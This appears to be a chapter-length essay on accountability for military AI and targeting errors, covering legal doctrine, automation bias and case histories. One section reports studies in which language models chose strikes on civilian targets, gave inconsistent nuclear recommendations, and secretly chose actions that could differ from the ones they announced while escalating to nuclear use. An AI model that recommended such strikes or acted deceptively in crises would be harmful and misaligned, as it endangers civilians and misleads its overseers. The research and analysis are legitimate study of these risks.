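One of Arkin's scenarios is based on an event in Afghanistan in 2006, when an American drone crew watched a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The crew did not attack because the rules protected cemeteries. In Arkin's scenario, the governor also blocks the attack.

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presents a system in which each rule has a logical form for the machine and a description in ordinary language for people. Commanders can switch rules on for a particular mission.

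The descriptions are meant for a second component, the "responsibility advisor", which is the subject of *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009). Before a mission, the advisor shows the operator which rules are in force and what the weapon may do, and the operator must explicitly accept responsibility before the mission can start. If the operator later wants to override the governor, the advisor displays the rule that the attack would break. Arkin anticipated the tracing condition by several years, because he wanted a named person to know the rules and accept the consequences before any shot.

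In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin expected such a weapon to behave better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It feels no fear or anger, may have better sensors than a person, and could report crimes by the soldiers around it. As evidence that soldiers often fall short, he cited a 2006 survey by the US Army's medical service, in which about 10% of American soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

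That evidence concerns cruelty, though, while a weapon's typical failing is error. Replacing an angry soldier with a machine prevents crimes committed in anger, but the machine will make mistakes of its own. We can't tell from the survey whether those mistakes would outnumber the crimes prevented, and Arkin tested his prototype only in simulation. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* observed that it wasn't clear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use his system.

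The main technical objection, which the computer scientist Noel Sharkey pressed for years, is that a governor can apply a rule only to what the sensors report. The rule "Do not attack civilians" is easy to store, but applying it requires someone or something to recognise a civilian. In the truck case, the governor would have received "launcher, 0.91", found no rule against attacking launchers, and allowed the missile to be fired. Step 4 also requires a number for how many civilian deaths a target is worth, which the laws of war do not provide.

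Others object that obeying the law isn't enough. Wood and Rebera argue that a system may correctly identify people who can lawfully be attacked but miss a reason not to attack them. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell decided not to shoot an enemy soldier because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers, although no rule protected him. Arkin could reply that soldiers may act out of revenge as often as out of pity, which is probably true in some units and not in others.

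I think the responsibility advisor is the weakest part of the design for settling who is to blame, because of the knowledge condition.

 

Operators who read a list of rules learn what the weapon is supposed to do, but not what mistakes it makes, such as confusing certain trucks with launchers. They sign without this information, much as customers click to accept a software licence. Their signature identifies them to an inquiry, and may designate them in advance as what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", people blamed for failures they had little control over. The advisor would be more useful if it also displayed the weapon's known errors and trial conditions, and if operators could refuse a mission without harming their careers.

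### Vincennes, Patriot and Lavender

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with recordings from the ship's combat system, Aegis. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was transmitting a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and then that it was descending towards the ship, but the recordings showed it climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about 220 seconds after learning of the possible threat, while the gun battle took up much of his attention.

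The inquiry blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack fit what they see to that expectation. The displays added to the problem, since the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgment. They slightly overstate the system's role when they write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner, because Aegis supplied correct readings that the crew had to interpret. Still, the crew would have done better to trust the readings, and Arkin used the case to argue for machines. Whether his governor would have saved the passengers depends on its rule for an aircraft that approaches a warship and doesn't answer repeated radio warnings.

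The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were closer to automation bias. On March 23, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because of its flight path and because it didn't answer an electronic request for identification. The crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the computer's classification criteria were much too broad and that the crew's training had not prepared them to spot false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

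On April 2 another Patriot unit killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of an American F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Nobody gave a separate order to shoot, so there was no interval for review. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as cascades of human and machine failures, made easier by a habit of defaulting to the automatic settings.

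The Patriot crews also encountered far more coalition flights than missile attacks. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine ballistic missile attacks. If Patriot had misidentified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms. Nearly a third of all alarms would then have been false, even though the computer classified 99.99% of the aircraft correctly. A crew that knew only the 99.99% figure would have trusted each alarm far too much.

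In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used a decision-support system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. He had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said it was wrong about 10% of the time in a sample that was checked. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and described himself as a "stamp of approval".

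The Israeli army denied this, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think the claim that each review took only seconds was probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

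The public evidence doesn't settle whether officers examined each target. A rule requiring analysts to do so doesn't show that officers did, and the officers' accounts are hard to check because the officers are anonymous. If Kahn and colleagues are right, responsibility would move up the chain of command but wouldn't disappear, because someone decided what score was high enough.

### What a quick review catches

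Take the officers' error rate and suppose that a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. If a reviewer catches a fifth of the errors, the number that gets through is

1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.20) = 80.

If the reviewer never rejects a correct recommendation, 980 go ahead, and 8.2% of them are wrong. The army can truthfully say that a person approved every one, but the review has reduced the error rate by less than two percentage points. Reviewing all 1,000 recommendations takes about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each, and would take 167 hours at ten minutes each.

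Giving reviewers more time helps only if they look at something that could reveal an error. Checking that the target is a man will catch the error if a militant's phone has passed to his sister, but not if it has passed to his brother or if the software has confused two men with the same name. If most errors are like the last two, a reviewer could do this check perfectly and still catch few errors. Reviewers need evidence that the program didn't use, such as a new picture of the target from another angle.

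Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors when a program is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose engineers cut the error rate from 10% to 6%, but reviewers become less careful and catch 15% of errors instead of 50%. The number of errors that get through would then rise from 50 to 51 per 1,000 decisions.

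### Experiments with cadets and the public

In the largest experiment on military automation bias, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person did ten test rounds, with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In some rounds they got no advice. In the others, they answered, received advice supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

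People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The chance of switching after an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. This pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators trust it more than no training would, though switching wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

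In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared the groups on the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer, when its advice was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
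| Switched after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The lower two rows, which cover advice from both algorithms and analysts, are encouraging. Cadets paid attention to how well tested the source was, and the public hardly did. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, little better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjusted figures allow for this difference in skill, but perhaps not completely.

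The test was easier than the truck operator's job in one important way, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the algorithm's, while the operator saw the box round the truck first. The test also counted people as biased only if they switched answers. A cadet who misidentified a plane and then got the same wrong answer from the algorithm would not count, although the plane would be just as much at risk.

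Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias. This is doubtful because the 516 cadet trials they count roughly equal the total number of easier rounds with an algorithm's advice. The count therefore appears to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

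### Language models in simulated wars

Unlike an algorithm that labels aircraft, which gives one of two answers, a language model can propose a whole course of action, with reasons. Several researchers have tested what such models propose. They let the models decide alone, so the results show what a model might propose to an officer, but not what the officer would do with the proposal.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 for each of three models that are now old. In each conflict, a single model played six countries for 14 turns and chose three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on a refugee camp, a hospital and other civilian targets.

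| Model | Conflicts with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | about one in six | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | about one in three | 1.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | two in three | 3.47 |

Each conflict allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time, but these targets were clearly labelled and a lawful planner would never choose them. The average number of civilian deaths that Drinkall assigned to strikes on civilian or dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The death figures come from a handful of past attacks, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting harm.

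Nuclear decisions have received more attention. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

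No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and together the two made up between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model. The average also differed by country, at 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited them.

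The most useful result for anyone who has to review such advice is how inconsistent the models were. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. This is a clear failure of tracking, because the recommendation changed when the facts and reasons had not. Some of the variation comes from a setting, which users can turn down, that makes a model choose its words partly at random. But an officer who asks once sees one confident answer and no sign that the next might have been different. Asking five times is an easy check, although agreement doesn't prove that the advice is good. Gemini, the most consistent model on these questions, also chose nuclear use most often.

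*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports more alarming results from a longer game. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. None chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal gesture to surrender.

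The two studies count different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

of games. That explains some of the gap, but nowhere near all of it. Payne's models were also playing against an opponent, in a contest that always produced a winner, and a model that has learned how strategy games usually go may have treated the crisis as one of them.

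One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns. On the 19th, facing defeat, it chose a large nuclear attack, which the game's random-accident rule then raised to all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, had predicted a conventional attack on that turn, largely because GPT-5.2 had held back until then.

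## Legal responsibility of commanders, states and manufacturers

Lawyers look for a person, a state or a company to hold responsible, because no court can try a language model for recommending a nuclear strike or a targeting program for marking the wrong truck. The evidence they need depends on which of the three they pursue. To convict the operator or the commander of a war crime, a prosecutor must normally prove what that person knew and intended. Holding the state responsible requires proof that it broke an international obligation. The supplier may be liable if it sold a defective product, but in the truck case all of these claims could fail.

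### The operator's mistake

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Its general rule is that a crime requires both intent and knowledge. The operator intended to hit the truck but believed it was a rocket launcher, and so did not intend to attack civilians. A mistake about the facts is a defence whenever it removes the required intent, even if the mistake was careless. Judges may doubt that anyone sincerely held an absurd belief, but the program's score of 0.91 makes it easy to believe that the operator was sincere.

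A separate crime covers attacks that the attacker knows will do clearly excessive harm to civilians. It doesn't apply to the operator either, unless the operator recognised the people beside the truck as farm workers.

Courts disagree about whether recklessness, which means going ahead despite being aware of a serious risk, is enough to make someone guilty of a war crime. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo, and held that recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) have mostly read its statute as requiring near certainty that the harm will follow. An operator who approves a strike while thinking the target may well be a farm truck might be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the ICC's.

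Automation bias helps the defence under either standard. Operators who trust the program more are less aware of any risk, and someone who never thought about the risk was negligent at most.

National military law goes further. The American military code punishes neglect of duty and treats a killing through gross carelessness as involuntary manslaughter. The truck's operator would have a good defense to both charges, because the commander had ordered crews to clear each mark within ten seconds.

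### The commander's orders and the commander's subordinates

A commander can be guilty for giving an order or for failing to control subordinates. The Yugoslav tribunal's appeal judges dealt with both in 2004, in the case of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić. They held that commanders are guilty of ordering a crime if they give an order knowing there is a substantial likelihood that someone will commit a crime in carrying it out.

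With an error rate of 2%, the truck's commander could be almost certain that the program would make a wrong mark within a day. That alone would not make the commander criminally liable, because a soldier who fires on a wrong mark in good faith commits no crime. But if crews had reported that half the marks were farm vehicles and the commander had kept the time limit, a prosecutor could argue that the commander had ordered indiscriminate attacks, meaning attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

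Command responsibility, the second route, has four elements in the Rome Statute:

1. The commander had effective control over the forces concerned.
2. Those forces committed a crime that the court can try, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
3. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or were about to.
4. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or have it investigated and punished.

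The case against the truck's commander fails on the second element because the operator committed no crime. Oddly, a careless commander could go to prison if the operator had murdered the farm workers, but the same carelessness is not a war crime when it leads the operator to make an honest mistake.

Even where a soldier did commit a crime, the third element, that the commander knew or should have known of it, can be hard to prove. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, consider the argument that commanders who know what a system can do should have known what it would do. The Blaškić appeal judges rejected a negligence standard under their own tribunal's statute and required information that had put the commander on notice of crimes. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader, but a system that acts at machine speed may give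 no warning before it does harm. Malik and colleagues also quote the judges' remark that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice", but that remark concerns orders, so it supports their point less well than the ruling on notice.

Prosecutors could not avoid the second element by treating the program itself as the subordinate, because the rule requires a crime, and a program has no intent or knowledge with which to commit one. A commander also cannot hand a program over for punishment, and the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. The approach has some merit, since the rule is meant to make commanders supervise what they control, and a commander can switch off a program or restrict it to certain roads, which is tighter control than anyone has over a platoon. But states would have to create a new offence before courts could convict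 a commander for failing to supervise a machine.

### Kunduz

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Humans misidentified the building, so the case shows how much accountability victims can expect when AI plays no part in the error.

The US military published a redacted version of its inquiry in April 2016. The crew had been looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized, about 400 metres from the hospital. They had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, and their data link had failed. After someone fired a missile at the aircraft, they moved to a wider orbit, from which the coordinates they had received pointed to an empty field. They chose the nearest large building that fitted the description and sent its coordinates to headquarters before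 firing, but nobody there noticed that they matched the hospital's. The attack lasted about half an hour, and MSF telephoned American officers during it.

Investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. They found no war crime, because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, were reprimanded, removed from command or subjected to other administrative measures, and none faced a criminal trial. The military paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. MSF asked for an independent inquiry but never got one.

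The Kunduz strike was not unusual. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares it with an August 2021 strike in Kabul that killed 10 civilians, including seven children, after Americans misidentified their target. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. Armies were making the same kind of mistake as the truck operator, usually without criminal penalties, long before they had software to help identify targets. Philosophers who attribute the responsibility gap to machines therefore give too little weight to how many errors the law already leaves unpunished.

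### The findings on Minab

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that American forces had probably carried out the strike on the girls' school in Minab and that it was a war crime. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site without sufficiently verifying it. The mission considered this reckless rather than simply negligent, because the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

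The mission's report isn't legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The finding also depends on recklessness being enough for this crime. A criminal court would have to identify a person and prove what that person knew, since it couldn't convict one officer based on what the whole army knew. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have done more to make its case convincing.

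None of this establishes what part, if any, targeting software played, so for now Minab is useful evidence about the law on unverified targets but not about AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that military investigators blamed the analyst's missed note and the unlinked computer systems. Semafor's sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed human error. The Pentagon could settle the question by publishing its inquiry. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the officer in charge submitted a first version in April and Central Command, which ran the war, has held on to it since. In June a Senate committee approved a bill that would limit Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel money until he releases the findings, according to Amnesty International USA.

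### The state's duty to pay

A case against a state is easier to make than one against its soldiers. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which courts widely treat as a statement of the law, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own. An army is an organ of the state, so its attacks count as the state's conduct whether the operator, the program or both chose the target.

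Malik and colleagues point out that writers on autonomous systems often discuss the wrong rule, the one for private groups acting under a state's control. Under that rule, which is much stricter, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the United States was not responsible for all the acts of the Nicaraguan rebels, even if it had financed and equipped them and helped to select their targets. The stricter rule might matter if the supplier's employees had run the truck program in the field, but not for soldiers in uniform.

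For a state to be responsible, the act must be attributable to it and must also breach one of its obligations. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applies this standard to Minab and argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Proving such a breach does not require showing that the state meant to kill civilians. In the truck case, the six-second check and the lack of a trial on farmland would be good evidence of a breach. The state would reply that a longer check was not feasible because launchers drive off. That might excuse the short check, but not the missing trial, which the army could have held months earlier.

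A state that has broken its obligations must make full reparation. It has to restore what it can, pay compensation for the rest and, where money isn't enough, acknowledge the wrong or apologise. Victims' families can seldom enforce this themselves, because governments normally bring international claims and states are usually immune from suits in one another's courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity from Italian lawsuits over Nazi massacres, although nobody disputed that the massacres were crimes.

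Political pressure sometimes wins compensation that a lawsuit can't. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Families received $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others, 25 to 50 times the payment for a death at Kunduz. The Iranian families received more mainly because their government had a case before an international court. Fault had little to do with it, since both crews made honest but avoidable mistakes.

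### Weapons review

The state also has a duty before a weapon is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

A careful reviewer of the truck program would compare the army's intended use with the trials. The army expected to hunt launchers in farm country but tested the program on a desert range, a mismatch a lawyer could see without knowing anything about neural networks. The reviewer could approve the program for deserts only or require a trial on farmland. Either condition would also help a later inquiry, because a commander who had read it could hardly claim not to have known of the program's limits.

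However, officials might never submit the program for review. It recommends targets but fires nothing, so they could classify it as an information system. The words "means or method of warfare" seem broad enough to include software that selects the trucks an operator considers attacking, but each state decides how to interpret its duty to review. States must also decide how much retraining turns an approved program into a new one. If the supplier retrains the program with 2,000 more pictures, for example, its error rate may fall for farm trucks but rise for buses.

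The rule doesn't set a maximum error rate either. A weapon that nobody could aim at a military target would fail, but reviewers have to judge how many errors are too many. States also don't have to publish their reviews. According to Malik and colleagues, no government has ever published its review of a cyber weapon that uses AI, so outsiders can't tell whether states conduct such reviews or what conclusions they reach.

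### The manufacturer

In ordinary commerce, the supplier might be the easiest party to sue, because product liability often doesn't require proof of carelessness. A defect can be a mistake in making one item, a flaw in the design, or a missing warning. The truck program's training pictures included hardly any long loads, which looks like a design defect. If the supplier sold the program for use among farms without mentioning this, it also failed to warn.

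Matthias thought that makers escape blame for a learning machine because they can't predict what it will do. Courts rarely require such exact prediction. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that in negligence cases the defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it would happen. It cites *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody could have expected. The House of Lords still held the workmen's employer liable, because anyone could foresee that a child might get burned. On this approach, it is enough that someone could foresee that a system may misread farm vehicles, even if nobody thought of irrigation pipes.

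The European Union has adapted its product liability law to such systems. Blycha and colleagues note that under the new directive, a court assessing a defect considers a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

American military suppliers have a defence that ordinary manufacturers lack. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia but drowned inside the aircraft. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if

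1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that choosing a military design means trading safety against performance, which is the government's job. If suppliers had to pay for the government's choices, they would raise their prices.

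This reasoning applies more easily to a hatch than to a learned program. The government can approve a drawing that shows which way a hatch opens. For a learning system, it may approve only a goal, such as "recognises 95% of launchers", with everything else determined by the supplier and the training data. A court might not consider that goal a precise specification, and the supplier would then lose the defence. If the court did accept it, the program would still have to reach 95% in the conditions the contract describes.

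The third condition gives suppliers a reason to reveal the faults they know about, but no reason to look for others. A supplier that discovered the program's trouble with long loads and said nothing would lose the defence. A supplier that never checked could keep it, even though it deserves more blame than one that checked carefully and found nothing. *Boyle* protects military contractors only on these conditions, so Crootof's statement that they are "indemnified from product liability" is too strong.

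Foreign civilians face a further obstacle. Relatives of the passengers on Flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that had made parts of the *Vincennes*'s Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed *Koohi v. United States* in 1992. It held that in combat neither the armed forces nor their suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people the forces fire at, even when they fire at the wrong people by mistake. That court would probably also dismiss a suit by the truck driver's family, no matter how poor the training pictures were.

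### War torts

Crootof wants to close this gap by making states compensate victims. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligent driving, for which the victim can claim compensation even if the wrongdoer committed no crime. In a 2016 article, she proposed an international equivalent, "war torts", for autonomous weapons. She argued that such a weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody could be convicted. She proposed that the state that used the weapon should then be liable without proof of fault. In a 2022 article, she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

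The extension matters for the truck case because a rule limited to autonomous weapons wouldn't cover a program that only made a recommendation. A narrow rule could also give armies a reason to keep an operator who approves every mark in six seconds, to avoid paying. Under the wider rule, the families would have to show that the state's missile killed their relatives and that the dead were civilians, but they wouldn't need to know why the program confused pipes with rockets.

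International law already holds states liable for some damage regardless of fault. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is liable in this way for any damage the object does on the ground. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million.

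In her 2026 article, Crootof says that payment would not eliminate accidents but would give victims formal recognition and armies a reason to take more care. How strong that reason is depends on the amount. Suppose a precaution costs *B* and prevents *n* wrongful deaths, and the state pays *D* for each death. The precaution saves the state money only if

*n* × *D* > *B*.

If a trial on farmland costs $400,000 and prevents 30 deaths over a campaign, the payment per death, *D*, must be more than about $13,300 for the trial to save the army money. At the Kunduz rate of $6,000, the 30 deaths would cost the army $180,000, so a planner who considered only money would skip the trial. At the lower Flight 655 rate of $150,000, they would cost $4.5 million, and the same planner would run it. Low payments may therefore comfort families without changing what armies do. The money also has to come from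 a budget that the people who buy and use weapons care about, because a general will hardly notice a payment from the national treasury.

One objection to war torts is that a rich state could pay compensation for killing civilians and carry on. This would be a serious fault if payment replaced prosecution, but Crootof intends war torts to exist alongside criminal law. A state that paid without investigating would still deny the families an account of what happened, so war torts would not satisfy Sparrow's demand that someone answer for each death. The scheme would need a separate duty on states to investigate and explain the deaths.

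Establishing who died and whether they were fighting is also difficult, and often has to be done in territory the enemy holds. An unscrupulous enemy might exaggerate its losses, or place civilians near military targets, knowing the attacker will have to pay. The tribunal could reduce awards where the enemy had deliberately put civilians in danger, but the victims would then lose money because of what their own government did.

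The greatest obstacle is getting states to agree. The states that use the most force would expect to pay the most, and they can already make voluntary payments without admitting anything. Crootof writes that arguing for more accountability now "feels like shouting into the wind". A state could still adopt the scheme alone for its own forces, as the United States did in a small way when it paid the families at Kunduz.

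### A negligence offence or stricter liability for suppliers

Prosecuting serious carelessness would deal more directly with the truck's commander. A new war crime could cover commanders who use a weapon without the precautions any competent officer would take, if civilians die as a result. It wouldn't require a guilty subordinate, so it would avoid the obstacle in the law on command responsibility. Several countries' military codes already punish negligent killing, so the idea isn't new to soldiers.

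Crootof opposes convicting people who have not acted wilfully, and thinks the high bar for war crimes is appropriate. A criminal conviction is a severe penalty for a misjudgment under fire, and courts judge with hindsight. Fear of prosecution might also lead officers to hide mistakes that other units need to learn from. These objections apply most strongly to the operator, who has seconds to decide, and much less to someone who sets a time limit or skips a test from an office weeks earlier. An offence limited to planning and deployment decisions would keep most of the benefit of a broader one and be less likely to make the nearest operator a scapegoat. Prosecutors would still depend on the army for evidence, as the Minab inquiry illustrates.

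Strict liability for suppliers, which Nissenbaum favoured for defective software, would leave the commander's time limit unchanged, and the state would end up paying for it. A supplier that had to pay for every wrongful death would include that risk in the price of the program. Blycha and colleagues, discussing AI agents generally, warn that strict liability could discourage people from using the systems at all if there is no practical way to manage and insure the risk. Some critics of military AI would welcome that, but suppliers might instead refuse to sell unless the government promised to cover their losses, which would remove the incentive that liability is meant to create.

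Combining state and supplier liability would avoid some of these problems. The state could compensate the families first, without proof of fault, and then recover the money from the supplier if the supplier had concealed a defect or failed to make reasonable checks. The ministry, which would have the contract, the test results and the lawyers, would then sue the supplier, so the families would not have to sue a foreign company over software they have never seen.

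## National rules and the conditions set by builders

A supplier that fears what an army will do with its program can refuse to sell it, or sell it only on conditions, without waiting for a lawsuit. Its engineers can refuse to do the work. Governments also write rules for their own forces. These limits mean little unless someone can check whether people follow them.

### Two refusals

After the Second World War, a research scientist at an aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles. Wiener refused and published his answer as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was no longer necessarily an innocent act, and that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He thought guided missiles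 could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

Wiener's prediction about missiles was too sweeping, since many guided weapons can now hit a single vehicle. But his reason for refusing to share his work doesn't depend on it. Someone who expects a customer to misuse an idea and hands it over anyway meets both the control and knowledge conditions for blame.

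Wiener admitted that his refusal was largely symbolic, because the scientist could, with enough effort, get the paper from the government body that owned it. Fenwick's *Pure Science* (1947), a column in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but of limited use.

In May 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative's managers asked David Parnas to join an advisory panel on computing that paid $1,000 a day (Parnas 1988, *SDI*). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, he spent two weeks writing papers on the problems and became convinced that nobody would ever build the missile shield. He resigned on June 28. The introduction to his 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, gives a second reason besides the untrustworthy software: he felt that the public was being misled and wanted no part in it. His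 resignation made news in the United States, Canada and Europe, which a critical memo from a panel member would probably not have done.

The usual objection to refusing is that someone less careful will do the work instead. Weizenbaum was right to reject this as an excuse, but it may still be a correct prediction. Suppose a careful supplier's program would get 2% of its marks wrong, and the army's second choice would get 3% wrong. Let *d* be the probability that a refusal makes the army drop the project. Refusing leads to fewer wrong marks on average only if

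(1 − *d*) × 3% < 2%, or *d* > 1/3.

Wiener's *d* was close to zero. The calculation leaves out both any good the program does and the effect of a public warning, which was most of what Wiener and Parnas achieved.

Google's experience supports the prediction that if one company refuses military work, others will take it on. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to today's Maven Smart System. Google let its contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Palantir took over much of the work, and the project grew. Nobody knows whether Google would have built it more carefully.

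### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

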